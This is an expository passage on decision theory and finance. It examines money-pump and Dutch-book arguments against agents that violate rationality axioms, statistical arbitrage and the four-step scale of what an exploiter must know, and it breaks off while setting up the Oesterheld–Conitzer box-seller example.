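Even if the probabilities are right, a positive expected profit may not come from anyone's mistake. Suppose the share that costs 100 is equally likely to end at 120 or 90. A buyer gains 5 on average. The state prices are one third for a rise and two thirds for a fall, so people pay twice as much for money after a fall as for money after an equally likely rise. This would be sensible if shares tend to fall when many people lose their jobs, because people would be paying extra for money when they need it most, as buyers of insurance do. The average gain of 5 would then compensate the share's buyer for agreeing to lose money at a bad time. A trader whose model leaves out the job losses will think the share is mispriced.

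To test whether a price is wrong, economists need a model of how much return investors should get for the risk. If the return looks too high, either the price or the model may be wrong. Economists call this the joint-hypothesis problem. Exploiters have the same problem, since an agent that loses to them on average may be getting protection against risk in exchange.

Hogan and colleagues designed their definition to avoid this problem. They reasoned that risk cannot explain a profit if the probability of a loss fades to zero. Jarrow and colleagues say that a statistical arbitrage contradicts every model of market equilibrium. They applied a revised test to US trading strategies from 1965 to 2000, including buying shares that had recently done well and selling ones that had done badly. More than half of the strategies qualified as statistical arbitrages. They also tested three sources of return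 that economists often treat as compensation for risk: holding the whole market, holding shares in small companies instead of large ones, and holding shares that are cheap relative to the company's accounting value. None of the three qualified, although holding the whole market and holding cheap shares made statistically significant profits. This suggests that the test can separate some rewards for risk from other profits.

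A trade can meet the definition of statistical arbitrage even if its expected profit is ordinary compensation for risk. *Statistical Arbitrage in the Black-Scholes Framework* (Göncü, 2014) gives an example in the standard Black–Scholes model, in which a share has a constant growth rate and volatility and there is no pure arbitrage. Hogan and colleagues had concluded that the model excludes statistical arbitrage too, because a trader who borrows to buy a share and holds it forever fails the variance condition. In Göncü's example, the trader instead sells as soon as the share is worth, say, 5% more than the debt. If the share's growth rate exceeds the interest rate by more than half the square of its volatility, the price eventually reaches that target with probability 1, and the trade meets all four conditions of the definition.

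In one of Göncü's examples, the share grows at 16% a year, the interest rate is 4% and the volatility is 20%. Growth exceeds the interest rate by 12 percentage points, when 2 would be enough. But suppose the trader has overestimated growth and it is really 4%, the same as the interest rate. The share still has about a 95% chance of reaching the target. In the other 5% of cases, the trader eventually loses almost the whole price of the share, so the average profit is zero. A long run of successes would therefore be weak evidence that the trader had found a real opportunity.

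Jarrow and colleagues exclude trades like Göncü's. They accept a trading rule only if it would not produce a statistical arbitrage in an efficient market, and they reject rules that quickly reduce the trader's exposure to risk. But applying the restriction requires deciding which price patterns an efficient market could produce, and this again requires a view about the normal risk premium. Their results also depend on a formula for how the mean and variance of profits change over time, which they extrapolate from 35 years of data. Their definition makes it harder to mistake a risk premium for a mispricing, but a trader still needs a model to tell them apart.

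### A certain mistake with no certain profit

Davis and Hobson (2007), in *The Range of Traded Option Prices*, found a case between these two, in which a set of option prices neither allows an arbitrage that works in every model nor fits any model with no arbitrage. The prices are certainly wrong, but an exploiter may not know how to exploit them.

Suppose two call options on the same share expire on the same day, one with a strike of 100 and the other with a strike of 110, and both cost 2. No probability model makes both prices fair. If the share has any chance of ending above 100 under a model, the option with the lower strike is worth more and should cost more. If it has no chance, both options are worthless.

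| Exploiter's trade | Share ends at 100 or below | Share ends at 105 | Share ends at 120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy the 100 option and sell the 110 option | 0 | +5 | +10 |
| Sell the 100 option | +2 | −3 | −18 |

Which trade is an arbitrage depends on whether the share can end above 100. If it can, the arbitrage is to buy one option and sell the other, which never loses and sometimes gains. If it can't, that trade always makes zero, and the arbitrage is to sell an option that nobody will ever exercise. The exploiter needs to know only whether the share can exceed 100, not how likely that is. The first trade is the safe choice because it can't lose in either case, though it may not gain anything.

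This happens only on the boundary between two ordinary cases. If the 110 option cost 2.01, an exploiter could sell it, buy the 100 option and make at least 0.01 in every state. If it cost 1.99, some model would make all the prices fair. Davis and Hobson prove a general version for any number of options that expire on the same day. Prices that fit an arbitrage-free model fall as the strike rises, until they reach zero, and each further rise in the strike lowers them by no more than the last one did. If prices otherwise follow this pattern but stop falling before they reach zero, the right trade depends on the model.

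The problem also depends on the share price having no upper limit. Suppose the exploiter buys the 100 option, sells the 110 option and sells a further hundredth of a 100 option. It makes 0.02 if the share ends at 100 or below, makes a profit at every other price up to 1,102, and loses money above that. If everyone agreed that the share could not go above 1,000, the profit would be certain. Without a limit, the exploiter could sell a smaller fraction to raise the price above which it loses money as high as it liked, but it could never rule out a loss.

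Acciaio, Beiglböck and colleagues (2013), in *A Model-Free Version of the Fundamental Theorem of Asset Pricing*, remove it by adding to the market an option whose payoff eventually grows faster than any multiple of the share price, such as one that pays the square of the share price. The exploiter can spend part of the 0.02 on a little of this option as insurance against very high prices. If it makes both the extra sale and the insurance small enough, it can profit in every state, whatever finite price the insurance has. They prove that if such an option is traded and the other options' payoffs stay within some limits, either an arbitrage works in every state or some probability model makes all the prices fair.

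### A four-step scale

*Viability and Arbitrage under Knightian Uncertainty* (Burzoni, Riedel and Soner, 2019) puts many kinds of arbitrage into one framework. It assumes that traders share a rule for when one payoff is at least as good as another, but not necessarily a probability distribution. It also specifies which gains are "relevant", meaning that at least one trader wants them. An arbitrage is then a zero-cost trade that the rule ranks at least as high as some relevant gain.

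What counts as an arbitrage depends on the rule for comparing payoffs. Under the most cautious rule, one payoff is at least as good as another only if it is at least as high in every state. A less cautious rule ignores states with zero probability. If the rule compares expected payoffs under an agreed distribution, any zero-cost trade with a positive expected profit is an arbitrage, and a market has no arbitrage only if all its assets have the same expected return.

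In this framework an arbitrage has to be a single trade, so the two equally priced options need separate treatment under each model. *A Unified Framework for Robust Modelling of Financial Markets in Discrete Time* (Obłój and Wiesel, 2019) lists another kind of arbitrage that fits these options, in which every model has its own profitable trade. Together these ideas let us grade exploitation arguments by what the exploiter has to know.

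| Step | The exploiter profits if it is right about | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Certain in every state | The full list of states | Selling both coin tickets to Agent 1 |
| 2. Dependent on which states are possible | Which states it can ignore, or must include | Borrowing to buy a share that supposedly cannot fall |
| 3. Available in every model, but by different trades | Which group of models contains the true one | Two options with different strikes and the same positive price |
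| 4. Dependent on the exact probabilities | How likely the states are | Selling the heads ticket to Agent 2 |

At steps 2 and 3, the exploiter needs to know what is possible. At step 2 it needs this knowledge to establish that an arbitrage exists, while at step 3 it already knows that one exists and must choose the trade. The evidence against the agent is therefore stronger at step 3, because no model makes the agent's prices fair, even though the exploiter may fail to profit.

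An argument can move down the scale on closer inspection. The three football tickets gave a profit at step 1 as long as all three settled on the same score. If the exploiter knows that extra time could change the result of two tickets but treats this as impossible, the argument is at step 2. If it only thinks extra time is unlikely to matter, the argument is at step 4.

Some arguments at step 4 need much less precision than others. Burzoni and colleagues also consider a rule under which a payoff must have at least as high an expected value as the alternative under every distribution in an agreed set. Selling Agent 2 the heads ticket at 0.55 passes this test if the exploiter knows only that the chance of heads is between 0.40 and 0.54. If the range extends to 0.60, the sale fails, even if the exploiter's best guess is still 0.50.

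## Which money pumps work without a probability model?

An exploiter needs to know probabilities for some money pumps but not others, depending on which axiom the agent violates. Under the equal-information condition, as Gustafsson applies it in *Money-Pump Arguments*, the agent must know every offer in advance.

### Transitivity

Mr. S., the professor with cyclic preferences, paid $25 for each of three moves and ended up back where he started, as an assistant professor. This loss is certain, so it belongs at step 1 of the four-step scale. But he loses the money only because he decides on each offer without considering the ones that might follow.

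If he knows all three offers, he can reason backwards from the last one, which is called backward induction. He would accept the last offer, because he prefers the assistant's job to the full professor's. So when he is an associate professor, he can see that a further promotion would lead back to the assistant's job with $75 gone. He would rather stay an associate with $25 gone, so he refuses, having paid only once, for a promotion he wanted.

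Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, found that the exploiter can beat this kind of foresight by reversing the order of the offers. Suppose Mr. S. is an assistant professor again. The department head makes up to three offers, and accepting any of them ends the dealings:

1. Pay $25 and remain an assistant professor.
2. If he refuses, become a full professor for free.
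3. If he refuses that too, become an associate professor for free.

He would accept the third offer, since he prefers being an associate professor to being an assistant professor. At the second offer he is therefore choosing between full and associate professor, and he would choose full. So at the first offer he is choosing between full professor and assistant professor minus $25. He prefers the assistant professorship for its higher salary, so he pays the $25 and keeps the job he already had.

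An older pump by Rabinowicz also worked against agents who look ahead, but only on the assumption that they would keep trusting their own rationality even after an irrational choice. In the newer pump, every choice that backward induction recommends ends the dealings, so Mr. S. needs to trust his own rationality only at points he could reach rationally. If differences of a cent don't change his preferences, a longer series of such offers can take more than a million dollars from him.

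The exploiter also needs a fee small enough for the agent to accept. The forum post *Intransitive Preferences You Can't Pump* describes an agent whose preferences are so weak that it won't pay even the smallest coin to satisfy them. The exploiter could instead charge a tiny chance of having to pay $1, though the post expresses doubt that arbitrarily small chances exist. With this fee, the exploiter cannot lose but may collect nothing, so it has a pure arbitrage but not a sure profit.

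Mongin (2012) points out in *The Extended Money Pump Argument* that the classic pump works only on cycles of strict preference, and an agent can violate transitivity without having such a cycle. One example is a coffee drinker who can't taste a difference of one lump of sugar. Gustafsson's solution is to offer the coffee drinker gambles.

| Gamble | Die lands on 1 or 2 | Die lands on 3 or 4 | Die lands on 5 or 6 |
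|---|---|---|---|
| G1 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| G2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| G3 | 2 | 3 | 1 |

G1 gives the coffee drinker a better coffee than G2 if the die lands on 1 or 2, and one that tastes the same otherwise. The coffee drinker should therefore prefer G1 to G2 and, for similar reasons, G2 to G3 and G3 to G1. This is a strict cycle, so the exploiter can use the reversed offers to charge a cent for keeping G1. The coffee drinker loses the cent however the die lands. The die doesn't have to be fair, as long as the coffee drinker thinks each column is possible.

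### Completeness

Suppose an agent has an apple and cannot compare it with an orange, even if a cent or two is added to either side. An exploiter offers the agent an orange for the apple, then offers to return the apple for the orange and a cent. The agent has no preference against either trade. If it makes both, it ends up with its original apple and one cent less.

But the agent doesn't have to make both trades. If it stops after the first, it has an orange, which it doesn't consider worse than the apple, and the exploiter has only swapped an orange for an apple. Suppose the orange is worth 10 cents more to the exploiter than the apple. The exploiter then gains 1 cent if the agent makes both trades and loses 10 cents if it stops after the first, so the exploiter profits on average only if the agent makes the second trade more than ten times in eleven. The exploiter therefore needs a probability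 model of the agent, which puts this pump at step 4.

The agent can avoid the loss with a policy of never choosing an option worse than one it has already refused. After giving up the apple, it will not accept the apple less a cent. It never has to act against its preferences here, because it has no preference between the orange and the apple less a cent.

Gustafsson tries to close this escape with a pump that forces the agent to pay. The agent again starts with the apple, and accepting any offer ends the dealings:

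1. Pay 1 cent and keep the apple.
2. Pay 2 cents and keep the apple.
3. Swap the apple for the orange.
4. Swap the apple for the orange and pay 1 cent.

He assumes that the agent is cautious, so it avoids any choice that might turn out worse than the alternative and can't turn out better. At the fourth offer, the agent might accept or refuse. It should therefore accept the third, since refusing risks ending up with the orange less a cent and can't lead to anything it prefers to the orange. It might accept or refuse the second offer, because it can't compare the apple less 2 cents with the orange. It therefore pays the cent at the first offer, since refusing risks a 2-cent payment and can't lead to anything it prefers to the apple less 1 cent.

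An agent with the policy pays nothing. It refuses to pay 1 cent, and after that it will not pay 2 cents. It can then take the orange or refuse it. If it refuses, it will not later accept the orange minus a cent.

Gustafsson thinks that rationality cannot require this. He assumes that the rationality of a choice depends only on the outcomes the agent can still reach, and by the fourth offer the free orange is gone. The forum post *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* objects to this assumption. Gustafsson admits that his argument would fail if rationality required agents to keep to a plan whenever they do not prefer to abandon it, but he sees nothing irrational about abandoning a plan in that case. Even if he is right, an agent that reliably follows the policy keeps its cent. The forced pump is certain to take money only from an agent that expects it might later make a pointless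 payment.

### Independence

Money pumps against violations of independence involve real uncertainty. In the earlier example, an agent prefers $1 million for sure to an even chance of $3 million, but reverses that preference when both chances of winning fall by a third. Suppose the agent values a chance of a prize at a fixed fraction of the prize: 0.40 for a two-in-three chance, 0.30 for an even chance and 0.25 for a one-in-three chance.

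| Gamble | Value to the agent |
|---|---|
| $1 million for sure | $1,000,000 |
| Even chance of $3 million | $900,000 |
| One-in-three chance of $3 million | $750,000 |
| Two-in-three chance of $1 million | $400,000 |

The agent has a ticket that pays $1 million if a die lands on 1, 2, 3 or 4. Before the roll, an exploiter offers to swap it for a ticket that pays $3 million if the die lands on one of those numbers and a coin then lands heads. The new ticket has a one-in-three chance of paying out. The agent values it at $350,000 more than its own ticket, so it pays $100,000 to switch. If the die lands on 5 or 6, both tickets are worthless. Otherwise the agent has an even chance of $3 million but would rather have $1 million for sure, so it pays another $50,000 to switch back.

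| | Die lands on 1–4 | Die lands on 5 or 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's result if it never trades | +$1,000,000 | 0 |
| Agent's result after trading | +$850,000 | −$100,000 |
| Loss | $150,000 | $100,000 |

The agent makes both choices because of how it responds to odds of two in three and one in two, but its loss doesn't depend on those odds being right. Even if the die or the coin is loaded, the exploiter makes at least $100,000, so the pump is at step 1.

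Armstrong (2009), in *Money pumping*, distinguishes pumps like this from the one that beat Mr. S. After a "strong" pump, the agent has exactly the assets and lotteries it had before, and none of the lotteries has come due, so the exploiter can repeat the pump immediately until the agent runs out of money or changes its preferences. A "weak" pump leaves the agent where it would have been without trading, apart from the fees, but a lottery may have come due in the meantime. Once the die has landed, the exploiter has to wait for another lottery. Armstrong proves that agents whose preferences satisfy the other axioms are open to strong pumps exactly when they violate transitivity. If they satisfy transitivity too, they are open to weak pumps exactly when they violate independence. Two losses at step 1 can therefore lead to very different total losses over time. He adds that an agent that violates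 independence can look ahead and protect itself.

### Naive, sophisticated and resolute choice

Philosophers distinguish three ways of choosing when an agent expects its preferences between the remaining options to change.

A naive agent picks the plan it currently likes best and takes the first step, without asking whether it will keep to the plan. Before the roll, that plan is to switch to the coin-toss ticket and stay with it. The agent switches, changes its mind after the roll, and pays twice.

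A sophisticated agent uses backward induction. It predicts that it would switch back after the roll, sees that it would be paying for nothing, and keeps its original ticket.

A resolute agent also chooses the best plan, but then carries it out. It pays $100,000 for the coin-toss ticket and refuses to switch back.

The exploiter can still take money from the sophisticated agent with a different set of offers. Suppose the agent already has the coin-toss ticket. Before the roll, the exploiter offers to go away for $100,000. If the agent refuses and the die lands on 1, 2, 3 or 4, the exploiter will offer it $1 million for the coin toss. The sophisticated agent knows that it would accept, so refusing the first offer amounts to taking a two-in-three chance of $1 million, which it values at $400,000. It pays the exploiter because it would then keep a ticket it values at $750,000, less the fee.

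| Agent's choices | Die lands on 5 or 6 | Die lands on 1–4, coin lands tails | Die lands on 1–4, coin lands heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse both offers | 0 | 0 | +$3,000,000 |
| Pay the exploiter to go away | −$100,000 | −$100,000 | +$2,900,000 |
| Refuse to pay, then sell the coin toss | 0 | +$1,000,000 | +$1,000,000 |

Paying leaves the agent $100,000 worse off in every state than refusing both offers would. But a sophisticated agent expects that if it doesn't pay, it will sell the coin toss, and paying is $1.9 million better than selling if the coin lands heads. The certain loss is therefore relative to a plan that the agent could follow but believes it wouldn't.

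The same offers fail against the other two types. A resolute agent refuses both. A naive agent refuses to pay, because it plans to keep its ticket, but then sells the coin toss anyway. The agent has no guaranteed loss, and the exploiter has spent $1 million on an even chance of $3 million. Whether the exploiter profits now depends on the coin, as it did when Agent 1 refused one ticket and left the exploiter with the other. The exploiter can make a certain profit from a naive agent, but only if it knows how the agent chooses.

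A similar pump works on the preferences in Maurice Allais's original 1953 paradox. Many people prefer $1 million for sure to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. They also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. Suppose such a person will get the 11% chance of $1 million if a fair coin lands heads, and the three-way gamble if it lands tails. Before the toss, an exploiter asks for $1 to go away. If the person refuses, the exploiter will offer after the toss to replace whichever gamble comes up with the one the person prefers, for $2. The person would accept in either case. But before the toss, the person has a 50% chance of $1 million, a 5% chance of $5 million and a 45% chance of nothing, with or without the swaps. Refusing therefore means paying $2 for the same odds, so the person pays the $1 instead.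 The person has to believe that the coin is fair, but the exploiter doesn't.

Resolute choice defeats all of these pumps if agents are capable of it. *Money-Pump Arguments* considers several accounts of how they might be. If a resolute agent still prefers $1 million to the coin toss after the roll, it acts against its preference by keeping the toss. If it changes its preferences to match the plan, it gives up the preferences that the pump was meant to criticise. If it makes itself unable to deviate, it uses an option outside the choices described, and an exploiter could set up a case where that option costs too much. If it values keeping to plans for their own sake, Gustafsson thinks it is giving weight to sunk costs.

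These objections are about whether the agent is rational and don't show that it loses money. An agent that keeps to its plan pays the exploiter nothing for what it already has. Gustafsson accepts that people who revise their preferences can escape, but he takes this as support for his view of the original preferences.

### Continuity

A person who would accept no risk of death for a second candy bar violates continuity. Suppose they have two bars and a one-in-a-million risk of sudden death. They would rather have one bar and no risk, and they would rather pay ten cents to have two bars and no risk than have just one bar. So they will pay ten cents to remove the risk, and they would pay the same if it were one in a trillion.

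This loss is very probable but not certain. In 999,999 cases out of a million, the person would have lived and kept both bars without paying the ten cents, and in the remaining case the payment saved their life. Gustafsson calls this only "almost" a money-pump argument. It relies on a principle against paying a fixed fee for something that is arbitrarily likely to make no difference, which he concedes may be less plausible than the ban on paying for what one could keep for free. He also cites unpublished work by Kacper Kowalczyk on a rule that violates continuity but satisfies the other three axioms. An agent who follows this rule cannot be pumped for a sure loss.

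The exploiter therefore needs some information about probabilities. Suppose that to remove the risk, it has to supply a $1 million treatment if the danger occurs. If it charges ten cents each time, it breaks even when the risk is one in ten million and loses 90 cents on average when the risk is one in a million. This is a step-4 pump, but the exploiter doesn't need a very precise probability estimate, because it can pick a risk far below the break-even point and still charge ten cents.

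The buyer may reply that this is just insurance. Gustafsson answers that someone who considers death infinitely worse than losing a candy bar should pay any finite sum to remove even the smallest risk of death, which he finds fanatical. But he grants that an infinite difference in value may justify such payments.

### Ambiguity aversion

Suppose one ticket pays $100 if a fair coin lands heads and another pays $100 if someone draws a red ball from an urn of red and black balls in unknown proportions. Many people prefer the heads ticket, and they also prefer a ticket on tails to one on black. They are averse to ambiguity, meaning they would rather bet on known odds than unknown ones. Daniel Ellsberg made such preferences famous in 1961. If their credence in red were below one half, their credence in black would be above one half, so no single probability for red explains both preferences.

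Ellsberg denied that people like this have to give up utility, and the forum post *The Ellsberg paradox and money pumps* also claims that nobody can money-pump them. Elga and Gustafsson (2026), in *Money pumps for agents who are ambiguity-averse or ambiguity-seeking*, accepted by the *Journal of Philosophy*, argue that an exploiter can money-pump them. Earlier arguments assumed that the agent was naive, that it used a strong form of backward induction, or that its preferences met detailed structural conditions. Elga and Gustafsson's proof assumes much less, and neither the agent nor the exploiter needs a probability function.

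They assume that the agent's preferences are transitive and complete both before and after it gets new information. They also assume that once the agent has learned something, it compares bets only by what they pay in the states that are still possible. They call this principle Learning Elimination.

| Ticket | Heads and red | Tails and black | Heads and black | Tails and red |
|---|---|---|---|---|
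| Heads | $100 | 0 | $100 | 0 |
| Red | $100 | 0 | 0 | $100 |
| Tails | 0 | $100 | 0 | $100 |
| Black | 0 | $100 | $100 | 0 |

Suppose someone has seen both results and will tell the agent only whether they "match", meaning heads with red or tails with black. The proof is as follows.

1. Before the news, the agent prefers heads to red, and tails to black.
2. If the results match, only the first two columns remain. The heads and red tickets pay the same in both, so the agent is indifferent between them. It is also indifferent between tails and black.
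3. If the results do not match, only the last two columns remain. The heads ticket now pays the same as the black one, and the red ticket pays the same as the tails one.
4. Since its preferences are complete, an agent that hears "no match" likes red at least as much as black, or black at least as much as red.
5. If it likes red at least as much as black, it also likes red at least as much as heads, because heads and black are now equivalent. So whichever news it hears, it will like red at least as much as heads, although it now prefers heads.
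6. If it likes black at least as much as red, then whichever news it hears, it will like black at least as much as tails, although it now prefers tails.

The agent knows that one of its preferences will disappear or reverse, whatever it learns. The argument requires the agent to regard both kinds of news as possible, but this follows from its preferences. If it ruled out a mismatch, for example, it would already be indifferent between heads and red.

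To turn this into a pump, suppose that red is the ticket the agent will come to like, and that it now prefers heads by more than $2. It starts with a heads ticket that carries a $1 charge, payable whatever happens. The exploiter offers to go away if the agent accepts a $2 charge instead. If the agent refuses, it will hear the news, and the exploiter will then offer it a red ticket with no charge. After either kind of news, it would take the red ticket, since it would like red at least as much as heads and would save $1. Before the news, it prefers heads with a $2 charge to red, so it accepts the higher charge and is $1 worse off in all four states than if it had refused every offer. This is a step-1 loss. Elga and Gustafsson describe a different series of offers that exploits naive agents.

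Defenders of ambiguity aversion can resist the argument in several ways. Some theories describe ambiguity-averse agents as having incomplete preferences, like the agent with separate buying and selling prices for football tickets. Step 4 does not apply to such an agent, so the exploiter has to use the weaker pumps against incompleteness. A resolute agent can decide in advance to keep the heads ticket after the news. A defender can also reject Learning Elimination and let payoffs in states the agent has ruled out keep affecting its choices, though this seems harder to justify. Agents that use ambiguity only to break exact ties also escape, because they would pay nothing to avoid it, but Elga and Gustafsson do not count them as ambiguity-sensitive.

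Another response is to redescribe the outcomes. Bradley (2015) argues that people may value chances themselves, and that the same increase in a chance may be worth less to them the higher the chance already is. On this view, Ellsberg's preferences are compatible with standard Bayesian decision theory. The heads ticket gives a known even chance of $100, while the red ticket gives an unknown chance. If the agent cares about that difference, the two tickets have different outcomes even when both pay $100, so step 2 of the proof fails.

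Bradley and Stefánsson, in *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency*, note that similar considerations apply to preferences for fairness. In an example from Mark Machina, a mother with one treat and two children prefers tossing a coin to choosing a child herself. Before the toss she is indifferent between the children, but afterward she prefers to give the treat to the winner. Gustafsson defends her on the grounds that a treat given fairly is a different outcome from a treat given unfairly. A defender of ambiguity aversion can ask why known chances should not count in the same way.

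### What each pump requires

In every case the exploiter has to know the agent's preferences and be able to deliver what it offers. The table lists what else it needs.

| Axiom or pattern | Kind of loss | What else the exploiter must know | Step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transitivity | Certain, and often repeatable | Whether the agent looks ahead | 1 |
| Completeness, unforced pump | Certain only if the agent makes both trades | How likely the agent is to make the second trade | 4 |
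| Completeness, forced pump | Certain | That the agent is cautious and lacks a policy against choosing options worse than ones it has refused | 1 |
| Independence | Certain, but one-off | Whether the agent is naive, sophisticated or resolute | 1 |
| Continuity | Very probable | That the chance of having to deliver is small enough | 4 |
| Ambiguity aversion, with complete preferences | Certain | How the agent's preferences will change with the news, and whether it is naive, sophisticated or resolute | 1 |

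## When does an expected loss show that an agent is irrational?

Some money pumps give the exploiter a profit only on average, so whether the loss shows that the agent is irrational depends on whose probabilities are used to calculate the average.

Suppose Anna thinks there is a 60% chance of rain tomorrow and Ben thinks there is a 40% chance. Both are coherent. Anna pays Ben 0.50 for a ticket that pays 1 if it rains. By her probabilities, she gains 0.10 on average and he loses 0.10. By his, the reverse is true. If an expected loss under someone else's probabilities made an agent irrational, this trade would make both of them irrational. Adopting Ben's view would not solve the problem for Anna, because she could then make a trade with someone who put the chance at 20% and have an expected loss under that person's probabilities.

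If tomorrow is dry, Anna loses 0.50. The loss doesn't show that she was irrational, or even that her estimate was wrong, since she gave a dry day a 40% chance.

### The equal-information condition

Some exploiters know more than the agent. Suppose a company director knows that a buyer will announce a takeover tomorrow at $130 a share. The director buys shares today at $100 from an investor who has seen only the public news, and makes $30 a share without risk. The investor's price may still have been the best estimate from public information. The equal-information condition excludes exploiters like the director.

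Arguments about updating need this condition too, because otherwise they would count against agents that update correctly. Suppose an agent gives the home side a 0.60 chance of winning if its striker is fit and a 0.30 chance if not, and thinks the two cases equally likely. It quotes 0.45 for a ticket on a home win and will condition on the team news when it is announced. An exploiter who has already heard the news can buy a ticket at 0.45 if the striker is fit and sell it back at 0.60 after the announcement. If the striker is unfit, the exploiter can sell a ticket at 0.45 and buy it back at 0.30. It makes 0.15 in either case, though the agent has done nothing wrong. So even a loss in every state is not evidence of irrationality if the exploiter chooses its trades using information that the agent lacks.

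The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a similar distinction. When an agent's credences are incoherent, anyone can work out the loss from its credences and utilities, without knowing more about the facts than the agent does. *Money-Pump Arguments* cites a different proposal by the philosopher R. A. Briggs, who suggested that the exploiter may know more than the agent as long as the exploiter behaves as the agent expects. An agent that knew the exploiter bought home tickets only after good news would treat an offer to buy as good news and raise its price to 0.60 before trading.

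People with the same information can assign different probabilities. Anna and Ben may have read the same forecasts and weighed them differently. A critic needs a reason to prefer one set of probabilities before counting an expected loss against either of them.

### Losses that the agent itself expects

An agent cannot easily dismiss its own probabilities. Suppose Agent 2 thinks the chance of heads is 0.55 but plans to pay 0.60 for a ticket that pays 1 if the coin lands heads. By its own probabilities, it will lose 0.05 on average. An exploiter can make this loss certain by selling Agent 2 the ticket at 0.60 and buying an identical one from it at its usual quote of 0.55.

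The same method works for any plan that an agent expects to lose by, if it will take any bet that it considers fair. Let X(s) be the agent's gain from the plan in state s, and suppose that the average of X(s) under the agent's own probabilities is −c. The exploiter offers a side bet that pays the agent

−c − X(s) in each state s.

The average value of this side bet is −c + c = 0, so the agent considers it fair. But the plan and the side bet together lose c in every state.

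An exploiter that merely disagrees with the agent cannot lock in a profit by trading with the agent alone. If it thinks the coin is fair and sells Agent 2 a heads ticket for 0.55, it can lock in its expected profit of 0.05 only by buying a heads ticket from someone else for 0.50.

The Lewis–Teller strategy against bad updating plans uses this method. The agent in the football example thought it had a 0.50 chance of selling a ticket for 0.10 too little, so its expected loss was 0.05, the same amount the exploiter took from it with certainty.

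For an expected loss to show that an agent is irrational, the agent must also expect to end up with less of what it cares about overall. People who buy insurance accept an average loss of money so that they have it when they need it most, and someone who enjoys gambling may think the fun is worth the extra 0.05.

Even when the loss is real, its cause may be unclear. In *Dutch Books, Money Pumps, and 'By Their Fruits' Reasoning*, the philosopher Richard Pettigrew argues that a losing set of bets may show that the agent responds badly to its credences, not that the credences themselves are irrational. He gives the example of a person who responds to falling in love by eating nothing but mud and leaves for a week. The response is irrational even though the love isn't.

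Pettigrew also points out that credences may usually, but not always, lead to the matching bets. Suppose an agent has a credence of 1/1,001 in each of 1,000 propositions, exactly one of which must be true. Its credences add up to less than 1, so an exploiter who buys a bet on every proposition at the agent's prices is sure to profit. But if each credence has an independent 99% chance of producing the matching bet, the exploiter gets all 1,000 bets less than once in 20,000 attempts. If even one is missing, the profit is no longer certain. Once all the bets are in place, the Dutch book works without a probability model, but predicting that the agent will make them requires a probability model of the agent.

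### Objective chances

Objective chances are another candidate for probabilities that an agent should accept. According to the Principal Principle, which David Lewis named, credences should match known chances. Someone who knows that a coin has a 0.4 chance of landing heads should have a credence of 0.4 in heads. Someone unsure of the chance should average the possible chances, weighting each by their credence that it is the true one.

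An agent can violate the Principal Principle and still be coherent, so that no set of bets is certain to make it lose money. In *An almost-Dutch Book argument for the Principal Principle* (2018), Pettigrew shows that an exploiter can instead find bets that lose the agent money on average under every possible chance function (an assignment of a chance to each proposition).

For example, suppose a bag contains coin A, which has a 0.4 chance of landing heads, and coin B, which has a 0.5 chance. Someone has drawn one of them. An agent that knows these chances is 90% sure that the drawn coin is A. Its credence in heads should be 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.41, but it quotes 0.45.

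The exploiter sells the agent a package for 0.52, containing one heads ticket and a tenth of a ticket that pays 1 if the coin is A. The agent values the package at 0.45 + 0.09 = 0.54, so it expects to gain 0.02. But the package is worth 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.50 on average if the coin is A and 0.5 + 0 = 0.50 on average if it is B, so the agent loses 0.02 on average either way.

| Coin drawn | Agent's result if heads | Agent's result if tails | Average under that coin's chances |
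|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.58 | −0.42 | −0.02 |
| B | +0.48 | −0.52 | −0.02 |

To prove the general result, write the agent's credences as a vector c, and each possible chance function as a vector p of the same length. The credences satisfy the Principal Principle if c lies in the closed convex hull of the possible chance functions, meaning that it is an average of them or a limit of such averages. If c lies outside, let c* be the nearest point in the hull, and let the stakes on the various propositions be S = c − c*. The average payout of these bets under any probabilities p is S·p, which is each stake times the probability of its proposition, added up. Because c* is the nearest point,

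S·p ≤ S·c* < S·c for every possible chance function p.

The exploiter sells the bets at a price halfway between S·c* and S·c. The agent expects to gain but loses on average under every possible chance function.

Conversely, suppose c is an average of possible chance functions. The agent's expected gain from any set of bets is then the same average of the expected gains under those functions. If the expected gains under those functions are all negative, the agent's expected gain cannot be positive, so the agent has no reason to accept the bets.

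This argument belongs at step 4 of the scale, since the exploiter can lose. But it requires less of the exploiter than most arguments there, who needs only a correct list of the possible chances and doesn't have to know which coin is in play. If every chance were 0 or 1, each possible chance function would describe a state. An expected loss under every chance function would then be a loss in every state, and any coherent agent would be safe from it.

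Whether the expected loss shows that an agent is irrational depends partly on what the agent knows. Suppose another agent is also 90% sure that the coin is A but mistakenly thinks that coin B has a 0.9 chance of landing heads. Its credence in heads should be 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.45. It makes the same quotes, buys the same package and loses the same amount on average, but it has followed the Principal Principle and is wrong only about coin B.

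The argument also assumes that chances should guide bets. Someone who denies this has no more reason to care about an average calculated from chances than Anna has to care about one calculated from Ben's credences. Pettigrew's theorem requires such a person to accept only that they should not prefer one action to another when the other has a higher expected value under every possible chance function. This seems more modest than the Principal Principle, but it still requires chances to guide preferences, which a rule against certain losses does not.

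### A predictor and two boxes

A third source of probabilities is the record of someone who predicts the agent's choices. The best-known case is Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick first discussed in print in 1969. A transparent box holds $1,000. An opaque box holds $1 million if a reliable predictor predicted that the agent would take only that box, and nothing otherwise. According to causal decision theory, an agent should judge a choice by what the choice would bring about. The prediction has already been made, so the agent should take both boxes and gain an extra $1,000. According to evidential decision theory, an agent should judge a choice by the outcome it would expect if it learned that it had made that choice, so it should take only the opaque box.

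Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, devised an offer that makes a follower of causal decision theory lose money on average. A seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and the buyer may take one or neither. Yesterday the seller put $3 in each box that she predicted the buyer would not take. Both agree that her prediction is right with probability 0.75. The buyer has no source of randomness that the seller cannot predict.

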